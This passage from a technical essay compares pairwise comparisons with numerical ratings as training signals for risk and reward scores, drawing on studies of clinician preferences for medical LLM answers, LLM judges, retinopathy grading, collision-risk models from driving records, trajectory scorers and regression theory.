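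The gain is real but often small, and the proof gives no minimum. If the second rater added 100 instead of 1, the same method would be right only 50.002% of the time. In Wang and Shah's simulation of the two-item case, the method's error rate was about 45.5% when one rater added 1 to every value, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the method protects against any possible distortion, it loses a lot of accuracy when the raters are well calibrated. With two undistorted raters, its error rate was about 37.5%, although picking the higher rating would have been right every time.

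Wang and Shah extend the result to ranking many items when each rater scores one random pair. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, their method beats every method that uses only the order each rater gives. They also show that when each rater sees only one of two items, neither the mean nor the median rating is guaranteed to beat guessing, however many raters there are.

This result concerns how to use ratings people have already given, and doesn't show that asking for ratings is better than asking for comparisons. In the example with two clips, a single rater who watched both would always order them correctly under the same assumptions, which is a far larger gain than 7 percentage points. The proof also requires each rater's ratings to match the order that rater would give. Wang and Shah have in mind careful work such as reviewing scientific papers. They exclude quick online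 tasks, where people's ratings may contradict their own rankings and ranking is often easier and faster. A developer who has careful ratings should keep them, but the theorem gives no reason to require ratings from people who can't provide them.

### When people compare the wrong thing

Reliable comparisons are of little use if people judge a property other than the one the system needs. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) examined this with medical answers from 13 language models. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries chose the better of two answers in 26,804 comparisons, without knowing which models had written them. Clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, with −1 or −2 meaning a clinically meaningful failure.

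Elhassan and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons and compared the resulting preference scores with the failure rates for twelve of the models.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
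| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The model that clinicians liked best also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, at 18.0%. Elhassan and colleagues contrast this with the 7.2% rate of a "more conservative" model, but that model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came second in preference.

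They report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. In the twelve rows above, the correlation is about −0.06, whether calculated from the values or from their ranks. If −0.61 was calculated from the preference scores, it would mean that preferred models fail considerably less often, which would undermine the paper's argument. If it was calculated from rank numbers, with 1 for the most preferred model, it would mean that preferred models fail more often. The table supports neither reading, since preference and failure are almost unrelated in it, but twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

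The models also answered different questions, which makes even a correlation near zero hard to interpret. Models that can read images got difficult image-based cases more often, such as electrocardiograms, where 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. A preference score comes from pairs of answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out, just as a context offset does. A failure rate still includes that difficulty, so a model could give the safer answer in every pair and have a high failure rate because its questions were harder.

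Comparing the two answers within each pair avoids this problem. Elhassan and colleagues did this for 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose one answer and rated both.

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated worse | Preferred answer rated no better |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |

Clinicians rated the preferred answer safer in 54% of the comparisons, equally safe in 42%, and less safe in 4%. When the harmlessness ratings differed, the preferred answer was the safer one about 93% of the time, so preference and safety were much more closely linked than the title *Preferred, Not Safer* suggests. Part of that link may come from clinicians forming one overall impression and rating everything to match.

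The ties are still a problem for training a safety score. In 42% of the comparisons, a pairwise loss would push apart the scores of two answers that the clinician considered equally harmless, based on something other than safety. Elhassan and colleagues tried to identify that something by predicting the clinicians' choices from different groups of features. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than chance, the safety ratings alone reached 0.55, length, clarity and completeness together reached 0.59, and all the features combined reached 0.73, so the two groups largely overlap. The second group is not entirely superficial, because completeness can affect safety in medicine, for example when an answer leaves out a warning sign.

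The clinicians compared answers on overall quality rather than safety, so the study tests the effect of the question they were asked at least as much as the effect of the comparison format. Clinicians who rated overall quality from −2 to +2 might have favored the more harmful answer just as often. To isolate the format, researchers would have to ask clinicians which of two answers is less likely to harm the patient, and check those choices against separate ratings of how likely each answer is to cause harm.

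### Language models as judges

Many developers use language models as judges because human judgements are slow and expensive. Like people, these models can rate cases one at a time or compare them in pairs. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested single ratings. They collected 951 critiques of arguments about topics like ethics, politics and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1, both overall and on several qualities, and language models then rated the same critiques.

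The researchers measured the models' errors in two ways. The ranking error counts pairs of critiques of the same argument that a model puts in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the human rater considered further apart. The rating error is the average distance between the model's ratings and the human ratings, across the separate qualities and the overall rating.

| Judge | Ranking error | Rating error |
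|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |

GPT-5's ranking error was less than half the 0.173 of random ratings, even though it rated each critique separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered critiques better than GPT-5 nano, but its ratings were further from the human ones. So models, like ophthalmologists, can agree with a reference more on the order than on the scale. Letting the models reason at length before rating made little difference to the ranking error. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may do better on both measures.

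The experiment doesn't show whether the same models would have ordered the critiques better in direct comparisons. A model's verdict on a pair may depend on which answer comes first, which is one of several biases in model judges that Elhassan and colleagues list. A developer can detect this by repeating each comparison with the order swapped, but that doubles the number of calls. Judging every pair among 20 answers in both orders takes 380 calls, while rating each answer once takes 20. It makes sense to try both formats on a few hundred cases that experts have already ordered, and to keep single ratings unless pairs do clearly better.

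### Choosing the question, the format and the overlap

The question should name the property that the decision depends on. "Which scene is more likely to end in a collision within the next few seconds?" is better than "Which scene is worse?", because a judge could answer the second by thinking of discomfort, rudeness or the severity of a crash. If a system needs both likelihood and severity, the judges should answer two questions. But judges may not separate two properties consistently. When Cooper and colleagues had people rate how central a critique's target was and how strongly the critique hit it, raters differed in how they divided the credit between the two. The researchers advise using only the product of the two ratings.

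Judges also need to see enough to answer the question. Sharafi, Amanollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Does field of view matter?*, had five retina specialists grade images of babies' eyes twice, once whole and once cropped to the central region. Of the pre-plus grades they gave to cropped images, 17% became normal and 20% became plus when they saw the whole image. Because the grades moved in both directions, correcting each expert's cut-off would not remove these changes.

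Judges can agree closely even when they haven't seen enough to judge correctly. In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues (2026) had two ophthalmologists grade 30 single images. The two agreed on 26, and each gave all ten images that appeared twice the same grade both times. But 18 of the images came from babies whom doctors had diagnosed with plus disease after reviewing a full set of images. One ophthalmologist graded 14 of these 18 as healthy, and the other graded 17 that way. Asking them to compare single images instead would not have supplied the missing information. Where records show what happened, as accident records do, a developer can avoid this problem by building comparisons from outcomes.

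Comparisons are the simplest choice when judges have no usable scale and the decision needs only an order. Careful judges with a well-defined scale should give ratings, which also contain the order. Reference cases combine the two formats. In *P Score*, Binenbaum, Stahl and colleagues (2024) had 30 ophthalmologists sort 150 photographs of retinas into the three usual classes and, a week apart, match each photograph to the closest of nine reference photographs of increasing severity. Agreement (intraclass correlation) was 0.67 with the classes and 0.75 with the references, though some of the improvement may come from having nine steps instead of three. Because every doctor compares cases with the same references, the developer gets both comparisons and a shared scale from about as many judgements as ordinary rating requires.

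It can also be useful to collect both comparisons and ratings on some of the same cases. Elhassan and colleagues could measure the gap between preference and harmlessness only because they had the same clinicians' choices and ratings for the same pairs. Asking whether each case is acceptable at all also helps to give the score a zero point.

The last choice is how many cases the judges should share. If every judge rates different cases, a developer can't tell a strict judge from one who happened to get mild cases. Suppose a judge's ratings vary around their own consistent scale with a standard deviation of half a step. With 25 shared cases whose severity is well established, the standard error of the judge's estimated strictness is $0.5/\sqrt{25}=0.1$ steps, which is small enough for most purposes. With four shared cases it is 0.25 steps, and correcting for strictness may add as much error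 as it removes. Wang and Shah report that John Langford, programme chair of a machine-learning conference in 2012, found that adjusting for reviewers' different scales generally did harm. This may be because reviewers at such conferences rate only a few papers each, whereas the experts in the retinopathy studies graded whole sets of images.

Comparisons don't need a correction for strictness, but they still need several people to judge each pair. The gaps between Bradley–Terry scores depend on how the votes split, and one vote per pair gives only a very rough estimate of that. Extra votes help most on close pairs. The Norwegian ophthalmologists disagreed mainly near the class boundaries, so a fifth opinion on an obviously healthy eye would have added little. Developers should keep the individual votes, because a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split get the same label if only the majority verdict is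 recorded.

Some cases should also go to the same judge more than once, as 30 images did in the Norwegian test, to measure how much of the disagreement between judges comes from each judge's own inconsistency. Having judges grade a fixed set of cases every year would reveal drift like that which Moleta and colleagues found between 2007 and 2016. If the grades have changed but the order has not, the developer can adjust the threshold and keep the old comparisons.

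## Building comparisons from accident records: road collision warning

Accident records can supply comparisons without human judges, because hindsight shows which situations were leading to a crash. Li and colleagues trained their driving risk score this way. The score describes the interaction between a car and one nearby vehicle, and the system warns the driver when the score passes a threshold.

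### Why the records contain no probabilities

The training data come from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded about 2 million miles of everyday driving by 100 cars over a year. After processing the data, Li and colleagues had 180 conflict sequences, each containing a crash or near-crash, and 129 sequences of normal driving. In a near-crash, someone avoided a crash only by a rapid manoeuvre such as hard braking.

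Estimating collision probabilities would take far more data than ranking scenes. Suppose three in a thousand scenes of a certain kind lead to a collision. To estimate that rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value, a developer needs about 25 collisions, and so about 8,300 scenes of that kind. Few kinds of scene recur that often, because Li and colleagues describe each moment by 13 numbers, such as the vehicles' speeds, sizes and distance apart.

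The outcome also applies to a whole sequence, so if every frame before a crash gets the label 1, a frame five seconds before impact has the same label as the impact. Conflicts make up 58% of the 309 sequences but only a tiny fraction of real driving, so the frequencies in the data don't reflect how often collisions happen on the road.

### Three kinds of pairs

Li and colleagues build pairs from the order of events, from the contrast between conflicts and normal driving, and from simple physics.

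| Kind of pair | Riskier case | Less risky case | Weight within its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A later moment before impact | An earlier moment in the same event | Time between the moments, divided by the average for temporal pairs |
| Conflict–normal | Any moment in a conflict sequence | Any moment of normal driving | 1 |
| Physical | A recorded moment with one quantity made more dangerous | The same moment as recorded | Size of the change, divided by the average for physical pairs |

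For a physical pair, the program might shorten the gap between the vehicles, raise their closing speed, reduce the sideways distance between them or make a vehicle larger. These pairs can be made without knowing how the event ended, so the method also works on normal driving. For temporal pairs, the program limits the time between the two moments because comparisons over long intervals are less reliable.

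Each weight is also multiplied by a coefficient for its kind of pair. If temporal pairs are one second apart on average, a pair two seconds apart counts twice as much as an average one. The weights matter most where pairs imply opposite rankings, for example when a later moment has a lower approach speed.

### The training objective

Write $R(x)$ for the risk score of moment $x$, and $\ell_i$ for the Bradley–Terry loss on pair $i$, with weight $w_i$. The full objective is

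$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i+\frac{\lambda_1}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I}\bigl(R(x)-r^*\bigr)^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\max\bigl(R(x)-u,\,0\bigr)^2$$

Here $I$ contains the moments around impact and $U$ contains the other moments in conflict sequences. The second term is a regression loss that pulls the score of every impact towards the same high value $r^*$. The third term penalises earlier moments that score above a limit $u$, which is lower than $r^*$. If $r^*=10$ and $u=8$, an impact that scores 7 has a penalty of 9 before weighting. An earlier moment that scores 9 has a penalty of 1, and one that scores 7 has none.

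These terms correct part of the context offset, which the pairs can leave undetermined because no pair compares one conflict with another. If the scores peak at 9 in one conflict and at 90 in another, pulling the score at each impact towards 10 makes the two peaks comparable.

The scale has no fixed lower end, so the scores for normal driving can keep falling when all the pairs agree. The anchor therefore doesn't turn the score into a probability, and the developer still has to find the warning threshold by experiment.

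### Results on familiar and unfamiliar roads

The main model is a small neural network trained from scratch on about 10,000 pairs. Li and colleagues tested it on 100-Car events that they had held out of training, and then on crashes from SHRP2, a larger American driving study that played no part in the training. They compared it with four existing indicators:

- Two-dimensional time-to-collision (TTC2D) estimates how soon the vehicles would collide if neither changed its motion.
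- Time Advantage (TAdv) estimates the time between the two vehicles passing the same spot.
- The Emergency Index (EI) measures how strongly a driver would have to react to avoid a collision.
- The Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) measures how unusually close the vehicles are for the conditions.

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, train GSSM on normal driving without crash labels. A neural network learns the distribution of distances between vehicles in given conditions. The risk score is the base-10 logarithm of the number of encounters needed for an even chance of seeing a shorter distance than the present one. If 999 in 1,000 normal distances would be wider than the present one, that number is about 693, since $0.999^{693}\approx 0.5$, and the score is about 2.8.

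| Score | ROC area, 100-Car | Lead time, 100-Car | ROC area, SHRP2 | Precision, SHRP2 | Lead time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC2D | 80.11 | 3.29 s | 52.00 | 0.00 | 1.83 s |
| TAdv | 83.97 | 2.94 s | 44.20 | 75.60 | 0.75 s |
| EI | 83.86 | 3.45 s | 45.00 | 70.20 | 2.09 s |
| GSSM | 82.83 | 3.49 s | 76.50 | 93.70 | 2.63 s |
| Network trained on pairs | 97.06 | 4.32 s | 85.85 | 93.65 | 5.96 s |

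The ROC area here is the average percentage of normal sequences without a false alarm, over thresholds that catch 90% to 100% of the dangerous sequences. On the 100-Car data, the new model therefore raised false alarms in about 3% of normal sequences on average, against 16% for the best existing indicator. On SHRP2, the figures were 14% and 23.5%.

Precision is the percentage of warnings that were correct, at the best threshold that catches at least 90% of the dangerous sequences. On SHRP2 it was almost the same for the new model and GSSM. The ROC area averages over the whole range up to 100%, so the new model's advantage in ROC area probably comes from the crashes that are hardest to catch. There may not be many of these. When Jiao and colleagues prepared SHRP2 for their own tests, they could identify the other road user in only 110 crashes, and the hardest tenth of a test set that size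 is 11 crashes. Both precision figures also depend on the mix of dangerous and normal sequences in the test, which is very different from the mix on real roads.

The lead times also need careful interpretation. Conflict sequences in the 100-Car data begin at least 4.5 seconds before impact, so an alarm in the first frame of every sequence would give an average lead of at least 4.5 seconds. The new model's average of 4.32 seconds suggests that it often warned near the start. Conflict–normal pairs encourage this because they rank even the first frame of a conflict above all normal driving, whether or not danger was visible yet. Li and colleagues also measure lead time from the first time the score crosses the threshold, even if it then drops back. Jiao and colleagues measure it from the last crossing before impact, so a brief early alarm doesn't count.

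### Which pairs did the work

Li and colleagues also trained the network on each kind of pair separately, using up to 60% of the training events.

| Pairs used | ROC area, 100-Car |
|---|---|
| Temporal only | 90.9 |
| Conflict–normal only | 89.6 |
| Physical only | 61.4 |
| Simulated only | about 20 |
| All four | 95.6 |

The network learned from physical pairs whether each quantity should raise or lower the score, but not how to weigh one quantity against another. Temporal pairs gave the best results of any type used alone, although they never compare a conflict with normal driving.

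The simulated pairs came from a driving simulator in which every vehicle followed the same rule for keeping its distance. Li and colleagues describe the resulting score as near chance. Random scoring would get 5, so the network had learned something, but far too little to be useful. Simulation helped when real data were scarce, raising the area under the ROC curve from 70.8 to about 83.5, but the benefit almost disappeared with more real data.

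The average ROC area was 4.7 points higher with all four kinds of pair than with temporal pairs alone. The paper reports a rise from 65.5 with one kind of pair to 95.6 with all four, which overstates the benefit of combining them because the table's results for single kinds average 65.5 only when the failed simulation is included.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned GSSM itself on temporal pairs, but its ROC area on the 100-Car data rose only from 82.82 to 83.18, and its lead time only from 3.49 to 3.54 seconds. A new network did much better with the same kind of pairs, so GSSM's form was probably the obstacle. Fine-tuning could change which distances count as unusually close, but the score still had to be a percentile of distance. Such a score lies between 0 and 1, so even the largest possible gap between two scores gives a Bradley–Terry probability of only 0.73, and training keeps adjusting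 the model for pairs it already orders correctly.

Combining indicators worked much better. A weighted sum of EI and GSSM, each passed through an S-shaped curve, reached 96.08 on the 100-Car data with six learned numbers. This was almost as good as the neural network's 97.06, although the lead time was shorter, at 3.66 seconds. Using accident records to combine two existing indicators therefore achieved much of the gain in discrimination without a new risk model.

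### How much credit the ranking loss deserves

The network learned from crashes and near-crashes, while GSSM learned only from normal driving and TTC2D, TAdv and EI are fixed formulas. The main comparison therefore changes both the information used and the training method. To isolate the effect of ranking, Li and colleagues would have needed to compare the network with a classifier or regression model trained on the same events.

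With unlimited data and a flexible model, an ordinary classifier trained to tell conflict frames from normal ones would put all moments in the same order as a ranking model trained on conflict–normal pairs. These pairs draw their winners and losers from two separate pools, so by Pukdee and colleagues' result the ranking model's ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio between a moment's frequencies in the two pools. The classifier's ideal log-odds are the same, apart from a constant. A model trained on conflict–normal pairs alone beat every existing indicator on the 100-Car data, so a plain classifier might well have done so too. Any advantage of ranking over classification would have to come from the temporal and physical pairs, or from learning more efficiently with few events.

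The anchoring terms make it even harder to tell which part of the training produced the results. The term for impacts is itself a regression on a numerical label, and the paper reports no test without that term or without the upper bound. The paper also gives no values for $r^*$, $u$ or the weights, so readers can't judge how strongly the anchors shaped the score.

*RiskProp* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of dashboard-camera videos, comes closer to the missing comparison. It starts with a classifier that labels the collision frame 1, the opening frame of an accident video 0, and every frame of an accident-free video 0. It then adds two terms for the unlabelled frames. A pair loss penalises the model when a later frame scores below an earlier one, and a next-frame term uses squared error to pull each frame's output towards the model's output for the following frame.

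| Training | CAP videos | Nexar videos |
|---|---|---|
| Collision labels only | 0.358 | 0.298 |
| With the pair loss | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| With the next-frame term | 0.474 | 0.453 |
| With both | 0.483 | 0.472 |

The numbers measure discrimination at false-alarm rates of up to 10%, averaged over clips from before the accident. The next-frame term, a kind of regression, brought most of the improvement. The pair loss added little by itself, and a classifier that labelled the last two seconds before a collision as positive did better, with 0.412 and 0.420. These results may not carry over to Li and colleagues' system, since Zou and colleagues use no physical pairs and their pair loss requires only a tiny gap. Still, the results show that most of the success of a model trained on accident records can come from something other than ranking.

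### When risk falls before the end

Temporal pairs rest on the assumption that risk rises until impact. This is true on average for crashes. Suppose a scene has a 20% chance of ending in a collision, and a moment later the chance is either 40% or zero, with equal probability. Every crash comes from the branch where the risk rose to 40%. But only three in eight of the sequences that end without a crash come from that branch, so their average risk fell from 20% to 15%.

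Near-crashes end without a collision, so the assumption that later moments are riskier is much weaker for them. In driving records like these, the "impact" of a near-crash is the moment when the vehicles were closest. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second. The driver brakes hard, and the gap stops closing at 2 metres. The car was two seconds from a collision before it braked, but the danger may already be over when the gap reaches 2 metres. A temporal pair still labels that later moment as riskier, and the anchor pulls it towards the top of the scale.

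This could affect a large part of a data set, because near-crashes are much more common than crashes. Of the 4,875 SHRP2 events that Jiao and colleagues considered usable for testing, 4,593 were near-crashes. A developer could reduce the problem by using only the time before the driver reacts when taking temporal pairs from near-crashes. The SHRP2 annotations record when the driver reacted, if there was a reaction.

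Risk can also dip during a crash sequence. In one 100-Car crash that Li and colleagues show, the vehicles' speed difference shrinks for a while and then grows again. The learned score falls and rises with it, which they take as evidence that the network learned more than the time left before impact. Some of the temporal labels for this crash were probably wrong, since they rank the calmer moment above the more dangerous one before it. The network's scores may have gone against those labels because of the physical pairs, or because similar moments in other events were ranked in the opposite order.

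### A trajectory scorer that ranks and regresses

Developers of automated driving often have numerical labels. In the NAVSIM benchmark, an evaluator simulates a planned path through recorded traffic and scores it for safety, progress and comfort. *VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to train a planner that generates 1,024 candidate paths and a scorer that picks one of them.

The scorer's loss combines squared error, with a weight of 1, and a pairwise ranking term, with a weight of 0.5. For two paths whose true scores $y_i$ and $y_j$ satisfy $y_i-y_j>\delta$, the ranking term is

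$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-(S_i-S_j)\bigr)$$

where $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the predicted scores. Perfect predictions make both terms zero, so the terms conflict only when the model makes errors. Suppose two paths have true scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and $\delta=0.05$. Predictions of 0.84 and 0.86 have the same squared error as predictions of 0.96 and 0.74, but only the first pair is in the wrong order. The ranking term penalises that pair by 0.07 and the other by nothing. This makes sense for a planner, which only has to pick the best path in one scene.

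The planner scored 94.6 out of 100 when the learned scorer chose among 1,024 paths, and 99.3 when the evaluator chose the best of the same paths, so imperfect selection lowered the score by 4.7 points. Xing and colleagues did not test the two terms separately, and they acknowledge that they would need to do so to find out whether the terms improve selection.

Similar planners do about as well without a ranking term. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains its scorer only to predict the evaluator's component scores and reaches 94.5. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional ranking term but sets its weight to zero when training on real data alone, and reaches 95.1. These systems also generate candidate paths differently, so the comparison can't show whether ranking would have helped them. When Rao and colleagues added simulated scenes,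 they set the ranking weight to 0.05 and reached 95.6, but they had also more than doubled the training data.

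## Choosing a loss when numerical scores are available

The NAVSIM evaluator gives every candidate path a numerical score, so a planner's developers can choose whether to fit the scores themselves, the differences between them or only their order. Earlier comparisons of these options have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning and the ordering of speech recordings by quality. But in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 Atari experiments, neither preferences nor numerical returns consistently produced better agents. Lee and colleagues try to explain this variation by working out which properties of the data favour training on pairs.

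### A disturbance shared by a whole context

They compare difference regression with value regression, which fits each label directly by squared error. The data contain $N_x$ contexts, such as prompts, with $N_a$ labelled answers to each, which makes $N=N_xN_a$ labels in total. Each label is the true reward plus random noise, and the true reward of answer $a$ in context $x$ has two parts:

$$r(x,a)=f(x,a)+b(x)$$

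The model can represent $f$, but $b$ can be any function of the context, including one too complicated for the model to represent. It might reflect a strict grader who marked every answer to one prompt, or a prompt so hard that every answer to it is poor. Because $b$ adds the same amount to the label of every answer to a prompt, it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to that prompt.

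An offset can distort value regression if some answers occur mostly in bad contexts. Suppose a car's records contain two ways of braking on roads with and without ice, and a model gives each way of braking a single risk score because it cannot represent ice.

| Road | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Risk 2, one record | Risk 3, three records |
| Icy | Risk 7, three records | Risk 8, one record |

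Gentle braking is safer by 1 on both roads. Value regression predicts the average risk of each way of braking, which is 5.75 for gentle and 4.25 for hard, so the car would always brake hard. Difference regression compares records from the same road and recovers the correct gap of 1. More records in the same proportions would not help value regression. Lee and colleagues construct a case in their setting and prove that value regression keeps choosing badly however many contexts it trains on, while difference regression makes no mistakes, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast.

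The failure depends on the model being too limited to represent the effect of ice. Given enough data, a model that could represent it would get the order right with either loss, so a large neural network with good inputs may gain little from differencing.

Difference regression is also closer to ordinary regression than the word "pairwise" suggests. If $e_j$ is the model's error on answer $j$ and $\bar e$ is its average error in that context, then

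$$\sum_{j<k}(e_j-e_k)^2=N_a\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2$$

For errors of 1, 2 and 6, both sides equal 42. Training on all pairwise differences therefore amounts to subtracting the average error in each context and minimizing the squares of what remains. A prompt with 512 answers has 130,816 pairs, but the program doesn't need to form them.

### The two error bounds

For a finite class, where training picks the best of $M$ candidate scoring functions, Lee and colleagues give an upper bound on the error of each method. They measure the error after subtracting the context's average from the predicted and the true rewards, since only differences within a context affect which answer comes first. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared error of value regression is at most

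$$2\varepsilon+\left(\frac{22F^2+4FR}{N_x}+\frac{18\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}$$

and that of difference regression is at most

$$\frac{8}{3}\left(\frac{7F^2}{N_x}+\frac{12\sigma^2+8FR}{N}\right)\log\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

Only the bound for value regression contains the term $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the best candidate. More data does not reduce this error, because no candidate can represent the offset. In the braking example, $\varepsilon$ is about 4.7, which is large next to a true gap of 1.

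Both bounds contain $F^2/N_x$, where $F$ is the largest score any candidate can give. This term shrinks only as the number of contexts $N_x$ grows, because another hundred answers to the same prompt provide little information about how the model will do on other prompts.

$R$ is the largest possible label, and it can be far larger than $F$ if the offsets are large. In value regression, the term $FR$ shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, because an offset affects all answers to a prompt and adding answers does not average it out. Difference regression cancels the offset, leaving only the noise at the scale of $R$. The noise varies from answer to answer, so the term shrinks as the total number of labels grows. With $F=1$, $R=100$ and 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each, this term contributes 0.40 to the value regression bound and 0.13 to the difference regression bound, before multiplication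 by the logarithm.

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ averages out over all labels in both methods. The logarithm grows with the number of candidates $M$, since a larger class contains more functions that might fit the data by luck, but doubling $M$ adds only 0.69.

These are upper bounds with loose constants, so they are more useful for showing how the errors scale than for predicting which method will do better. With two answers per prompt instead of 16, the same calculation gives 1.07 for difference regression, again compared with 0.40, but the higher bound does not prove that difference regression would do worse.

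A small prediction error also doesn't guarantee good choices if the data rarely contain the answers the system might pick. Lee and colleagues show that the average value lost by always picking the top-scored answer is at most $2\sqrt{C-1}$ times the square root of the prediction error, where $C$ measures how rare such answers are in the data. If the rarest makes up one in 50 answers in every context, $C$ is 50 and the multiplier is 14. The multiplier is the same for both training losses.

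### Bias against variance in linear models

For linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, neither method always has the smaller bound. When the offset distorts the weights, value regression can have a bias, which is an error that remains even with unlimited data. Differencing removes this bias but also discards the information in the general level of the labels. This can increase the variance, which is how much the learned weights change from one random data set to another.

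Lee and colleagues illustrate what difference regression can lose with a model that has one weight $\theta$ and predicts $\theta$ for common answers and $2\theta$ for rare ones. If there is no offset, every common answer gives value regression a direct, noisy measurement of $\theta$. Difference regression learns only from pairs of one common and one rare answer, which make up about 2% of all pairs if 1% of answers are rare. Difference regression can have the advantage when a rare feature of the prompt adds the same amount to every answer's score, because it can ignore that feature, while value regression has to estimate the feature's weight from a few prompts.

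A simulation shows both effects. It has 200 contexts, each with eight labels for actions. The actions fall into two groups, and only an action's group affects its true value. In each context, most of the labels come from one group, which varies with the context. The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of difference regression, so a negative number means value regression led to better choices. The true values have a root mean square of 1, and the column headings give the size of the offset on the same scale.

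| Share of labels from the rarer group | No offset | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 10% | −0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.0592 | +0.1978 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

At 2%, only about 30 of the 200 contexts contain labels from both groups. Even so, value regression gains far less when there is no offset than it loses when the offset is large. Differencing does serious harm only in the top row, where no context contains both groups and the differences are pure noise. Value regression can still learn there because the group varies from context to context and the linear model connects the contexts.

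In the bottom row the methods barely differ, even with a large offset, because the offset is no longer correlated with either group. In the braking example, equal numbers of gentle and hard stops on each road would likewise give averages of 4.5 and 5.5, which is the right order. A developer who can choose which cases to label can therefore protect value regression from the offset by labelling the same mix of options in every context.

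Variety within a context matters only if the answers differ in features that affect their value. When Lee and colleagues made the true value depend on a feature that varied freely in every context, both methods had a regret of 0.0003, even though the sampling was as lopsided as in the 2% row.

Developers usually don't know how large the offset is or which features matter, so Lee and colleagues also train on a weighted mix of the two losses and choose the weight by cross-validation. They hold out whole contexts and pick the weight that best predicts the label differences within them. They test on differences because a test on values would favor a model that fits the offset. The mix's regret was close to that of the better method throughout the grid, except when one group was missing, because held-out differences cannot reveal errors in comparisons that never occur in the data.

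Lee and colleagues studied the same question with real text. They collected 1,000 prompts with 1,000 answers each, labelled the answers with each of three existing reward models, and trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts. For each of the other 200, the scorer picked one of the 1,000 answers. With 64 or more labelled answers per training prompt, difference regression had lower regret for all three sources of labels. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Labels from a reward model are cheap, but 64 human ratings for every prompt would be expensive, so few projects that rely on human raters could expect these gains.

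### Differences contain more than order

Despite these results, a developer may still have reason to keep the numerical scores. Suppose one pair of answers has labels of 0.9 and 0.1, another has labels of 0.52 and 0.48, and each label has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Difference regression pulls the first pair's scores 0.8 apart and the second pair's only 0.04 apart, which is sensible because noise could easily have produced the second gap. Training on order alone removes the offset just as well, but it treats both pairs alike and so loses the information about which pair's order is more reliable.

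Lee and colleagues ran one small test of training on order alone. They trained a scorer to guide a language model's search for solutions to competition mathematics problems, using either the estimated success rate of each step or only which of two steps had the higher rate. With a linear scorer, the order-only version solved 16 of 100 test problems and the version trained on rates solved 15. With a small neural network, the order-only version solved 13 and the other solved 10. Each version ran once, so these differences could easily be due to chance. They leave open whether the theory carries over to the Bradley–Terry loss.

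### Keeping the best advisory in ACAS Xu

Work in the 2010s on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how a loss can preserve the order of the options while keeping their numerical scores. Every second, the system either declares the aircraft clear of conflict or advises a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its designers computed a score for each of these five advisories in 120 million situations, and the aircraft follows the advisory with the highest score. The table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, but older certified aircraft computers needed one smaller than about 120 megabytes.

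In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network produced accurate scores but matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. In many situations the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can turn the aircraft the other way.

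A classifier trained only to name the best advisory would have avoided this problem. Julian and colleagues rejected that option because the system needs numerical scores. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages each advisory's score over several possible positions of the other aircraft. It can also add up the scores for several intruding aircraft.

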